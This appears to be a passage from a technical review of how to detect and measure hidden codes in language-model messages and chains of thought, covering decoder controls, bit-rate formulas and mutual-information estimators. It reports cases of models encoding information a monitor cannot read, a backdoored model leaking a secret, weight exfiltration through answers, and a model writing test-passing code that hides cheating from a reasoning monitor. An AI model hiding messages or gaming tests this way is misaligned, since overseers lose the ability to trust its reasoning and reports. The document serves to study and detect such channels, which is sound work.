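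Holding out payload values is a harder test. If the payload is one of 32 series of five states, the experimenter can train the decoder on 24 of the series and test it on the other eight. The decoder will read the new series if it has learned how each position records its state, but not if it has only learned to recognise 24 whole patterns. The test does not suit every code. Nobody can work out the sentence for an unseen election year from the sentences for the other 17, so failure on held-out years would not show whether the code exists.

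### Scoring by description length

Memorising takes more examples than learning a simple rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses this difference to replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort of learning.

They imagine that Alice has a set of inputs and their labels, while Bob has only the inputs. In the present case the inputs are messages and the labels are payloads. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same decoder on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total length is

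L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | next block of messages),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probability that the decoder assigns after training on the first i blocks. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot.

Suppose 1,000 messages each carry one of five possible payloads. Without a decoder, encoding the payload labels takes about 2.32 bits per label, or 2,322 bits in total. If a decoder learns the code after 100 examples and then gives the correct payload a probability of 0.9 every time, the first 100 labels take 232 bits and the rest take 137, for a total of 369. With a decoder that reaches the same level only after 800 examples, the total is 1,888 bits, even though the two decoders could have the same final accuracy.

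Voita and Titov tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's task. On the lowest layer of the network, the decoder was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy ranked the two in the wrong order. The description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Across ten decoder settings on this layer, accuracy was misleading in eight and description length in none. A second version of the measure, which directly penalizes the complexity of the decoder's weights, gave similar results. Researchers still use the approach, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

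Description length has an advantage over selectivity for arbitrary codes. A list of 18 sentences takes few examples to learn, whereas a list of 1,000 unrelated messages cannot be learned from a small sample. But the comparison with log₂ K assumes that all payloads are equally common. If they aren't, a decoder can shorten the description of the labels by learning their frequencies without reading the messages, so it is fairer to compare against a decoder that has only those frequencies. Description length also doesn't detect a decoder that relies on the topic, since a link between topic and payload may be very easy to learn.

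### Topic and length

Anwar and colleagues gave a comparison reader 2,000 loan summaries that contained no code. It still got 69% of the decisions right, because the applicants' finances partly predict the decisions. A decoder's 69% accuracy would therefore not be evidence of a code, even though it is well above the 50% expected from guessing between two decisions.

Length can have the same effect. If the payload is the number of steps in a calculation, longer messages will tend to have larger payloads even when every word means what it appears to mean. Assigning payloads to the questions at random prevents this. With a computed payload, the experimenter can train another decoder on the topic and length alone and see how much better the payload can be decoded from the full message.

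*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the reasoning for comparing a decoder's score on the full message with its score on a stripped version. Processing a text can remove information but cannot add any, so the score on the stripped version shows how much of the full score the remaining features could explain. If a decoder does as well with only the topic and length as with the full message, the result does not show that the wording matters.

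*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar confound in a model's internal states, where success was more common early in the chain of thought. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, to measure how much a decoder gains from recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 decoders beat the second control, so position did not explain all of their accuracy. An experimenter can similarly shuffle payloads among messages of similar topic and length. Any accuracy that remains after this shuffle comes from the topic or length, and the rest depended on something else in the text.

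### When the decoder misses a code

A decoder that performs at chance may be too weak to read the code. The best check is to plant a code of similar difficulty in similar messages and see whether the same decoder finds it with the same number of training examples. If it cannot, its failure on the suspected code is little evidence that the code is absent. The experimenter should also plot accuracy against the number of training examples, and collect more data if the curve is still rising at the end.

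The decoder may also have been trained to predict the wrong payload. In the coin-flip task, Skaf and colleagues found letters that might record the side of the coin or whether it had changed. Training one decoder for the side, one for the change and one for the final answer takes little extra work. But the more payloads an experimenter tries, the more likely it is that some decoder will succeed by chance, so the final test needs messages that weren't used in the earlier ones.

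Anwar and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment with loans shows that a prompted reader can miss information that a message contains. They removed the applicant's nationality from everything the readers received except the summary, then asked the readers to name the nationality. The trained model was right 44% of the time and the untrained model 46%. The summary didn't help either model, even though the experimenters tried to improve the prompt.

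Yet both models predicted the loan decision with about 88% accuracy from the same summaries and the redacted applications. In these data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant accepted, so a reader that answered "English" whenever it predicted a rejection would have named the nationality correctly about 88% of the time. The readers lacked the link between tone and nationality, which a decoder trained on labelled summaries could have learned. Even the model that wrote the code failed to read it when asked, so a sender's failure to decode its own messages is weak evidence that no code exists.

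### Accuracy by position

When the payload is a series of values, a single average can hide what the model is doing. Suppose a message should record ten values with five equally likely options each, so that guessing is right 20% of the time. All three patterns below average 44%:

| Pattern | Values 1 to 3 | Values 4 to 10 | Average | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first three values are right | 100% | 20% | 44% | 1 in 78,000 |
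| Every value is unreliable | 44% | 44% | 44% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 30% of messages are perfect and the rest are guesses | 44% | 44% | 44% | 30% |

For the first row, the average is (3 × 100% + 7 × 20%) / 10 = 44%. The last column assumes that errors and guesses are independent. Accuracy by position identifies the first pattern, and the share of fully correct messages separates the other two. If the last value is the answer to the hidden calculation, decoding that follows the first pattern doesn't help recover it.

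Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 69% on hidden five-step parity, and Schulz and colleagues found that its results were close to the first pattern. The first value was always right, and accuracy was near chance from the third value onwards. Two correct values followed by three guesses at 50% accuracy would average 70%.

The sharp drop fits their explanation that the model was only writing down values it had already worked out. If the model had read back each value and made a mistake in one step out of ten, accuracy would have fallen gradually, from 90% on the first value to 66% on the fifth.

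In the five-cup shell game, part of the same pattern can arise without any calculation. The first value is fixed, and if the two moves are equally likely, someone who knows the rules but not the instructions can guess the second and third values half the time and the fourth 37.5% of the time. Across all ten values, the best guess is right 40% of the time on average. A decoder can learn these frequencies from its training labels and ignore the message. An average of 44% would therefore be only slightly above this baseline, even though it is more than double the nominal 20%. Parity doesn't have this problem when the instructions are random, because both states are then equally likely at every step.

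A skipped value can also produce the same pattern. Schulz and colleagues sometimes saw a model leave out one value and record all the later ones one place too early. A decoder that goes by position will score the values before the gap as correct and most of those after it as wrong, even though the model is still following the calculation. Rescoring the message with the later values moved one place later will reveal the skip.

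Average accuracy can also mislead about the course of training. Schulz and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on correct examples of a nine-step running total with three possible states. Its average accuracy rose slowly for thousands of training steps, but it got no full series right until training step 4,300. The share of fully correct series was still below 10% at about step 9,500, then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps.

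In the knapsack test, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's accuracy fell to chance by about the twelfth of the 24 states, while GPT-5.5 made no errors at any position. Working out the values in advance is a much less plausible explanation for correct values at all 24 positions than for three correct values. The result still doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 read its own record, since the hidden task was parity.

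## Turning decoding accuracy into bits

Experimenters who want to compare codes convert decoding accuracy into bits, because the amount of information a decoder recovers depends on the number of possible payloads as well as on accuracy. A decoder that identifies a one-bit payload 90% of the time recovers about half a bit, while one that identifies a 30-bit payload only 10% of the time recovers about two and a half bits.

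The conversion is simplest when the payload is a random string of n bits, as in Roger and Greenblatt's test of paraphrasing. All 2ⁿ strings are equally likely, so the payload's entropy is exactly n. If M is the string that the encoder received and M̂ is the string that the decoder returns, the information that got through is

I(M;M̂) = n − H(M|M̂).

The last term is difficult to estimate directly, because an experimenter would have to count how often each string is decoded as each of the others. For n = 30 that table has more than 10¹⁸ cells, but a typical experiment has a few hundred messages. Practical estimators therefore replace the table with an assumption about how errors happen.

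### Counting whole messages

Roger and Greenblatt recorded only f, the share of messages the decoder recovered exactly. They assumed that when decoding failed, the message was completely scrambled, so a wrong answer was equally likely to be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 strings.

Someone who sees M̂ should then give probability f to the payload being M̂, and (1 − f)/(2ⁿ − 1) to each other string. The entropy of that distribution is

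H(M|M̂) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The first term comes from the one string that may be right and the second from all the others together. Subtracting both from n gives the estimate:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For n = 30 and f = 0.1, the two terms are 0.33 and 27.14, and subtracting them from 30 leaves about 2.5 bits. Roger and Greenblatt note that C is close to fn when n is large. Here fn is 3, about half a bit more than C, because the receiver doesn't know which messages arrived whole. The approximation is poor for short payloads. With 4 bits and f = 0.5, fn is 2 but the full formula gives only 1.05.

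Researchers on brain–computer interfaces, which let people choose among N options with their brain activity, have long used the same formula with N in place of 2ⁿ. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* notes that the formula can give unexpected results when errors are not evenly spread, but that assuming an even spread greatly reduces the data needed.

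With a random payload, the formula gives a lower bound on the information that got through, as Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge. For a given f, uncertainty is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong strings, so any other pattern of errors means that more information got through.

The bound still depends on a measured f. If 26 of 256 messages are recovered in full, a 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 7% to 14%, so the estimate ranges from 1.7 to 3.7 bits.

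### Counting single bits

A second method, which Roger and Greenblatt tried as a check, treats the message as n separate one-bit channels. If bit i comes back wrong a fraction fᵢ of the time, the uncertainty left about it is the binary entropy

H₂(fᵢ) = −fᵢ log₂ fᵢ − (1 − fᵢ) log₂(1 − fᵢ),

and the estimate for the whole message is

C = n − Σ H₂(fᵢ).

A bit that never flips contributes one bit of information, and so does a bit that always flips, because a reader can reverse it. A bit that flips half the time contributes none.

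Suppose that each of 30 bits flips 10% of the time, independently of the others. H₂(0.1) is 0.469, so each transmits about 0.531 bits of information, for a total of 15.9 bits. But all 30 bits are correct only 0.9³⁰ = 4.2% of the time, and with f = 0.042 the whole-message formula gives about 1 bit. The formula misses most of this information because it treats a string with one wrong bit as noise.

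The single-bit method fails in the opposite case. If a message arrives intact 10% of the time and is otherwise scrambled, each bit is wrong in about 45% of messages. The method then gives 0.2 bits instead of 2.5, because it treats the bits as independent when the correct ones arrive together. Roger and Greenblatt found that it drastically underestimated the capacity of some of their schemes.

A score of zero for whole messages is therefore weak evidence. If none of 256 messages is recovered in full, the true rate could still be a little over 1%. If bits flip independently, that rate would be consistent with more than 12 of the 30 bits getting through. Karpov's counting task shows a milder version of this effect. None of the 34 models reproduced a whole series once it reached 16 digits, but Claude Opus 4.5 got 29% of the numbers right at that length.

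Averaging the flip rates before applying the formula also underestimates the number of bits. In the reinforcement-learning run where Schulz and colleagues measured 69% accuracy on five hidden parity values, the average flip rate of 31% gives 0.5 bits in total. Applying the formula to each position separately gives between 1 and 2 bits, nearly all of them in the first two values. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* averages this way by applying one match rate to every pixel of an image.

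The best unit to score is usually the one in which mistakes happen. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's schemes, the 30-bit message consisted of six characters from an alphabet of 32, at 5 bits each. Suppose each character is decoded correctly 90% of the time and a wrong one is equally likely to be any of the other 31. Scoring by character gives 24.2 bits, scoring by single bit gives 21.2, and scoring by whole message gives 14.9.

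### Counting flips per message

Roger and Greenblatt's third method records how many bits are wrong in each message. To correct the decoder's string, someone would need to know how many bits to change and then which ones. If f_k is the share of messages with exactly k wrong bits, and there are (n choose k) ways to pick k bits from n, the estimate is

C = n + Σ f_k log₂( f_k / (n choose k) ).

This handles both of the earlier cases but has its own weakness. The table shows how many bits each method would give with unlimited data.

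| What happens to the 30 bits | Whole messages | Single bits | Flip counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrive 10% of the time, otherwise scrambled | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Each flips 10% of the time | 1.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| The first three are always right, the rest are guesses | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The largest figure in each row is the correct one. Flip counts leave out which bits were wrong, so they fail in the last row, which resembles the failing runs of Schulz and colleagues.

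Another problem with flip counts is that they can overestimate the information when data is limited. For a 30-bit message, the method has to estimate 31 frequencies, one for each possible number of wrong bits. If the decoder is guessing, the number of wrong bits should follow a bell-shaped distribution around 15. The formula counts any departure from that shape as information, even if it is due to chance. When Roger and Greenblatt ran the method on 256 random messages that carried no information, they got 0.1 bit.

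They attribute the method's high figures mostly to this overfitting. That may overstate its role, since flip counts never give a lower figure than the whole-message formula on the same data, and some of the excess may be real information in near misses. An overfitting error of 0.1 would not easily explain an excess of several bits.

### Apparent bits from sampling noise

Each of these estimates is zero when the decoder performs exactly at chance and positive when it does better *or worse*, so random deviations above and below chance can't cancel out.

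With a one-bit payload and 20 messages, a decoder that guesses gets 10 right on average. If it gets either 13 or 7 right, the formula gives 0.07 bits. A guessing decoder will miss 10 by at least 3 about a quarter of the time.

The whole-message formula avoids this when payloads are long. A guessing decoder has about a 1 in 4 million chance of matching any of 256 random 30-bit strings, so f is almost certainly zero, and so is the estimate. With a 4-bit payload, the same decoder would match about 16 of the 256, give or take a few, and almost any result other than 16 would look like some information.

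Splitting a long payload into single bits reintroduces noise. With N messages, a channel that carries no information appears, on average, to carry about 1/(2N ln 2) bits for each payload bit. For a 30-bit payload, that adds up to 0.08 bits with 256 messages and about 1.1 bits with 20.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they estimate how much information a nerve cell's response carries about a sound. In *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, the estimate rose with the number of response categories even for artificial random responses, whose true information was zero.

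One remedy is to set the estimate to zero whenever accuracy falls below chance, as *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* does. The average is still too high, because runs that score above chance by luck still count. This rule would also give zero bits to a decoder that reliably reads a one-bit payload backwards. The shuffled-payload control works better here too, if the experimenter reports the real estimate next to the shuffled ones.

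### Converting between units

Roger and Greenblatt report bits per answer, and give the length and entropy of typical answers so that readers can convert the results to other units. They calculated entropy by adding up the model's uncertainty before each token of an answer. The table uses their figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, to compare a 2-bit payload with the length and entropy of a typical answer.

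| | AlpacaEval (general requests) | AQUA-RAT (mathematics questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 1,274 bytes | 807 bytes |
| Average entropy of an answer | 783 bits | 521 bits |
| 2 bits, per 1,000 bytes | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 bits, per token | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 2 bits, as a share of the entropy | 0.26% | 0.38% |

The per-token figures assume four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English. Roger and Greenblatt's headline figure of at most 3 bits per kilobyte after paraphrasing corresponds to 2 bits per answer. Their shortest answers, from GPT-3.5-Turbo on the mathematics questions, were 748 bytes long, so 2 bits per answer is 2.7 bits per kilobyte.

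Bits per answer is the most useful unit if each answer contains one decision, while bits per kilobyte suits a long chain of thought. Dividing the hidden bits by the text's entropy shows how much of the available capacity a code uses, but the entropy has to come from the model that wrote the text. Roger and Greenblatt report entropy only for Llama-2, so dividing GPT-4's hidden bits by their figure of 783 would mix two models.

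Whether two bits are negligible next to 783 depends on the task. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte makes encoded reasoning mostly useless, but a limit that rules out hiding a detailed plan may still leave room for a single yes-or-no decision. In their demonstration, the choice among 18 opening sentences served to settle whether the user was liberal or conservative, which takes at most one bit. Tracking a coin takes one bit per flip.

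### Entropy, capacity and the information sent

A text cannot carry more information than the entropy of the distribution it comes from. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to design a defence against an attacker who has taken over a server and hides a model's weights in its answers. A looser limit, L log₂ V bits, depends only on the number of tokens in the text, L, and the size of the vocabulary, V (*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, 2025). Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which gives about 15 bits per token, so an average AlpacaEval answer of some 320 tokens could carry at most about 4,800 bits.

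The limit of 783 bits is much lower because most of those tokens would make no sense at any given point. This limit applies only if the coded answers follow the same distribution as ordinary ones. A model could exceed it by writing strange text, but that might attract attention.

Capacity in the strict sense lies below these ceilings. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) restates the classical result that codes can make errors arbitrarily rare in long enough messages at any rate below capacity, but not above it. An experiment with one encoder, one decoder and one distribution of payloads does not find that maximum rate. Roger and Greenblatt use "capacity" to mean the information that one particular scheme delivered, which is a lower bound on what the channel allows. For instance, their code of 16 opening sentences can deliver at most 4 bits, however much entropy the rest of the answer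 has.

Changing only the decoder can greatly change the estimate in bits. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the same 158 texts, each with a hidden word that a program had found. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 of the words, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. If the payloads had been random 30-bit strings, the whole-message formula would have given 29.8, 3.1 and 0.1 bits respectively. Across 7,200 texts in total, the study found 168 where the decoder failed but a program could reconstruct the payload.

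The payloads Tailor and colleagues used were ordinary words, which a decoder can partly guess. When they edited 58 texts so that the hidden word changed by one letter, Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original word in 44 cases and the new one in only 4. When they replaced the whole word, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The model seems to have corrected odd spellings back to likely words. Scoring against the original payload would have counted those 44 answers as successes. Random strings avoid this problem because no string is more plausible than another.

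The number of bits a model sends in a reasoning task depends on the entropy of the values it computes. In the knapsack test by Schulz and colleagues, GPT-5.5's error-free record of 24 parity states carried 24 bits, provided the instructions were random. In the five-cup shell game, a perfect record of all ten positions holds only 5.8 bits if the two moves are equally likely, because the rules make many of the positions predictable. The same record would hold 23.2 bits if each position were independent and equally likely to be any of the five cups.

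Recent papers report "bits per token" for several of these quantities. Some of these figures are payload lengths. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), a model with a planted backdoor writes a 32-bit secret into 32 tokens, a nominal rate of 1 bit per token. The paper also describes the secret as four ASCII characters, which would hold at most 28 bits because standard ASCII has only 128 characters.

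*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) compares schemes that embed between 2 and 6 bits per token. These figures also count bits embedded rather than bits recovered, and the paper reports extraction error rates of about 5% to 10% on 128-bit payloads. The amount of information lost depends on whether the rate counts failed messages or flipped bits. If 10% of messages fail completely, about 115 of the 128 bits get through on average, but if 10% of the bits flip, only about 68 bits of information get through. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) also counts embedded bits, defining payload capacity as the length of the secret divided by the length of the text.

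*SimpleMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify machine-written text, connects the payload rate to mutual information. Embedding 100 bits in 1,000 tokens is a rate of 0.1 bits per token. For no more than one message in 1,000 to fail, each token must carry on average at least

(0.999 × 100 − 1)/1,000 = 0.0989 bits

of mutual information. A designer chooses the rate, and this calculation shows whether the channel can support it.

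Other papers count only the bits that are recovered. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) defines embedding capacity as the bits per token that a scheme both embeds and extracts successfully. It also divides the recovered bits by the total information in the text, so a scheme that used all of that information to carry hidden bits would score 1. On this scale, 2 bits in an average Llama-2 answer score 0.0026. *STEAD* (2026) lists a scheme's capacity next to the model's entropy, but gives capacity per 1,000 tokens and entropy per token, so readers have to divide the capacity by 1,000 to compare them.

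Rinberg and colleagues report an upper limit on how much information any scheme could leak while passing their check. The check reruns the model with the same random seed and finds which tokens an honest server could have produced at each position. If it would accept four tokens, that position can carry at most 2 bits. The actual leak could be far smaller, so their figure is not directly comparable to a rate that a working scheme achieved.

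## Estimating mutual information and usable information

Roger and Greenblatt's conversions from accuracy to bits assume that the experimenter knows the payload's distribution. An auditor examining a trained model may only suspect a payload, such as an applicant's nationality or the model's intention to cheat on a test, and the messages may all be different. The mutual information between the messages and the suspected payload is still well defined, but the auditor has to estimate it from samples, and the common estimates err in known directions.

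### Counting in a table

The simplest method is to sort the messages into types, for instance by their opening phrase, and count how often each type occurs with each payload value. Let Y be the payload, Z the message type and p̂ the observed frequencies. Inserting the frequencies into the definition of mutual information gives the plug-in estimate:

Î(Y;Z) = Σ p̂(y,z) log₂( p̂(y,z) / (p̂(y) p̂(z)) ).

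On average, this estimate is too high. For N messages in a table with r rows and s columns, the excess is roughly

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the upward bias of mutual information estimates from frequency tables by writing mutual information as H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y,Z). A frequency table of N samples underestimates an entropy with k categories by about (k − 1)/2N nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If Y has r categories and Z has s, the joint entropy has r × s categories, so it is underestimated the most, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too large.

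Suppose an auditor collects 500 messages, with 16 possible payload values and 50 message types that are unrelated to the payload. The formula gives a bias of 15 × 49 / (1,000 × 0.693), or about 1.06 bits. If all values are equally likely, the exact average bias is about 1.14 bits. Each type occurs only about ten times, so it cannot appear with all 16 payload values, and the empty cells in the table look like a relationship between type and payload. An auditor who ignored this bias would conclude that the messages reveal more than a quarter of a four-bit payload.

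Subtracting the expected excess works if the table is well filled. The approximation requires every possible response to occur many times, as *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains, and the number of types observed may be lower than the number possible. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four corrections on the same tables. Where data were plentiful, the standard correction averaged 0.11 bits. In sparse tables it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. The other three corrections also failed in sparse tables, but without producing such obviously impossible values.

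It is safer to shuffle the payloads many times, as in the control for decoders, and recalculate the estimate after each shuffle. The shuffled tables keep the frequencies of the payloads and the message types, so they show how much information appears by chance. In the example, they would average about 1.1 bits. Suppose 999 shuffles range from 1.0 to 1.3 bits. An estimate of 1.2 from the unshuffled data would then be no evidence of a link, while an estimate of 1.6 would give p = 0.001. If the auditor used the payloads to decide how to group the messages, the auditor has to redo the grouping after each shuffle.

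Subtracting the shuffled average gives a rough correction, but it can make the estimate too low. Suppose 16 equally likely payloads correspond one-to-one with 16 message types. With 500 messages, the plug-in estimate is about 3.98 bits, close to the true 4. The shuffled tables average nearly 0.4 bits, so subtraction would give about 3.6. The bias is smaller when payloads and message types are strongly linked, because fewer cells of the table fill.

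### A lower bound from a decoder

If every message in the sample is different, each one appears to determine its payload. The plug-in estimate then equals the entropy of the payloads in the sample, even if the text is random, and the shuffled estimates are the same. The auditor therefore needs a method that generalises from one message to another, such as a decoder that assigns a probability q(y|z) to each possible payload y given the message z.

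The decoder's cross-entropy, L, is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) for the correct payloads. It has two parts:

L = H(Y|Z) + D,

where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. L is therefore at least as large as H(Y|Z), and

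I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y) − L.

Subtracting a decoder's cross-entropy from the payload's entropy, H(Y), gives a lower bound on the mutual information between messages and payload, which *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) calls the Barber–Agakov bound. With 16 equally likely payloads, H(Y) is 4 bits. If the decoder's cross-entropy on new messages is 3.2 bits, the messages carry at least 0.8 bits about the payload. A better decoder might raise this lower bound.

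Like accuracy, the cross-entropy has to be measured on held-out messages, and even then it has a margin of error. If the losses on 500 test messages have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the 95% interval around 0.8 bits is about 0.67 to 0.93 bits.

Using probabilities also preserves information that accuracy discards. A decoder that always narrows 16 payloads to two but can't choose between them is right half the time, for which Roger and Greenblatt's whole-message formula gives 1.05 bits. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the lower bound is 3 bits, which is correct if the message leaves both payloads equally likely. But a decoder that makes confident mistakes can be more accurate than chance and still have a cross-entropy above 4 bits, which makes the bound negative. Rescaling its probabilities on the tuning set may fix this.

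### Neural and contrastive estimators

The decoder bound requires probabilities for the payload, which is awkward if the payload is a long text, such as a program that the model writes after its chain of thought. Many neural estimators avoid this by training a critic, a network that gives a score f(y,z) to a payload y and a message z. The critic learns to score real pairs higher than pairs in which the message comes from another example.

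One such estimator uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(Y;Z) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs), in nats.

The exponential can let a few very rare pairs with high scores dominate the second average. If the sample contains none of these pairs, that average comes out too small and the estimate can exceed the true mutual information.

A contrastive estimator sets the critic a matching task. For each payload, the critic scores K messages, one of which really belongs to it. The estimate, known as InfoNCE, is the average of

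log₂( e^f(y,z) / [(1/K) Σ e^f(y,z_k)] ),

where z is the right message and the sum runs over all K of them. Since the right message is also in the sum, the fraction can never exceed K, so the estimate can never exceed log₂ K. With 16 messages the ceiling is 4 bits, and with 128 it is 7. A payload of 30 bits would need more than a billion messages in each comparison. An estimate close to the ceiling therefore means only that the true value is probably at least that high.

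*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes a trade-off between bias and variance when choosing an estimator. InfoNCE estimates vary little from sample to sample but can be far too low, while estimates from an alternative called NWJ are less biased but vary much more. Combining the two raises the maximum estimate to log(K/α), where α is a setting between 0 and 1, but also increases the variance.

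The contrastive method suits chains of thought because the model already supplies the probabilities. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) drew 16 chains of thought for each prompt. They compared the probability of an output after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all 16. The resulting estimate requires no separate critic, but with 16 chains it can't exceed 4 bits. They used it as a training reward to make the chain of thought more informative about the output.

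### How much N samples can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to any one estimator. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number B, and that for *every* possible distribution, B is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 96%,

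B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

In bits, this limit is 2 log₂ N + 7.2. With 500 samples, such a method can certify at most about 25 bits, and with 10,000, it can certify at most about 34. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof relies on the fact that different sources can produce samples that look alike. Suppose an auditor collects 500 messages and finds no repeats. The messages might come from a source with almost unlimited variety, but a source with only 25 million equally likely messages would also produce no repeats 99.5% of the time, and its entropy is only 24.6 bits. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a method that must also be correct for the smaller source can't give an estimate much above 25 bits.

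This limit doesn't apply when the experimenter chooses the payload, because its entropy is known in advance. Suppose a decoder correctly recovers 500 out of 500 random 30-bit payloads. If it spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all possible strings, its log loss on any payload is at most 36.6 bits, and a standard confidence bound on the cross-entropy gives a lower bound of about 27 bits on the mutual information. The limit matters for suspected payloads in natural text, where the auditor must also estimate the entropy.

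For these cases, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(Y) and H(Y|Z) with two separate models and subtracting. Each model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy it estimates, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it can still be accurate. On artificial data with a true value of 26.6 bits, it gave 26.5, while the Donsker–Varadhan estimator gave 14.8 and the contrastive estimator gave just under 7, its ceiling for 128 samples. Subtracting entropies gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences with their German translations.

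After shuffling, the estimate was −2.4 bits for the article pairs and −2.6 bits for the translations. An error of that size hardly matters next to 120 bits, but it would hide a payload of one or two bits, so the decoder bound is better for a yes-or-no payload.

### What later work changed

The theorem covers methods that must work for every distribution, and later work has made progress by assuming more about the data. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) found that neural estimates can be reliable if a few underlying variables account for the dependence being measured. The number of samples required then depends on those variables rather than on the number of measurements per sample. In artificial data with 500 measurements per sample, as few as 256 samples could be enough.

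Their procedure also repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data and extrapolates to remove bias, gives a confidence interval, and flags estimates that seem unreliable. A code that records one bit through small changes in phrasing may well have the simple structure the procedure requires, but their tests used images and artificial numerical data, so its performance on learned codes is still unknown.

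For text, the usual workaround is to convert each message into a list of numbers with a language model and then apply an estimator designed for continuous data. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) avoids the conversion by training a model to restore masked tokens in pairs of texts. When one text is completely masked, the model predicts the other without information from the masked one, so a single network supplies all the probabilities the estimate needs. The method did better than estimators that rely on conversion, and its estimates agreed well with human measures of summary quality. However, it used 100,000 samples on the artificial benchmark, and experiments on learned codes often have a few hundred messages.

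*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE so that, with a suitable setting, it approaches the Donsker–Varadhan bound as K grows.

### Conditioning on the prompt and the visible meaning

Text without a hidden code also shares information with the answer, so a high estimate alone is not evidence of a code. A chain of thought that ends with "so the total is 42" almost determines the answer, and none of that information is hidden. Some of the shared information may also come from the prompt. If a prompt asks for a poem, both the reasoning and the output will reflect that request.

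Conditional mutual information removes what the prompt already reveals, as the prompt-only control does for a decoder. If B is the prompt,

I(Y;Z|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,Z).

The mutual information between a chain of thought and an attribute of the output limits how much the chain of thought can help a monitor. If the attribute is equally likely to be yes or no given the prompt, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues calculate that the chain of thought must supply at least 0.12 bits about it for a monitor to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

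They also prove that information about the output as a whole is necessary but not sufficient for such monitoring. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters earned reward for passing two visible tests and for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Asked to remove nested items from a list, the model described a general solution, then wrote code that returned the expected results for the two tests. Such reasoning might help predict some details of the program without revealing that it cheats.

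Conditioning on the prompt still leaves everything that the message openly says. To isolate a code, the auditor also has to condition on the message's visible meaning, M:

I(Y;Z|B,M) = H(Y|B,M) − H(Y|B,M,Z).

In the loan experiments of Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, a reader predicted loan decisions with 69% accuracy from the stated income and expenses. Suppose a reader could reach 90% accuracy from the full summary. If both decisions are equally common and the errors are evenly split between them, the stated figures provide 0.11 bits about the decision and the full summary provides 0.53, so the other 0.42 bits come from something else in the text.

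Whether the remaining information is a code depends on how the auditor defines M, the message's visible meaning. If M contains only the figures, an open statement that the applicant seems unreliable will count as hidden information. If M is a summary that preserves the original's tone, a code that uses tone will count as visible meaning, and the estimate will miss it. One option is to have a reader who doesn't know the payload list everything the message states. The auditor can then repeat the estimate with shorter and longer lists to see how much it depends on them.

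### Information that is present but unreadable

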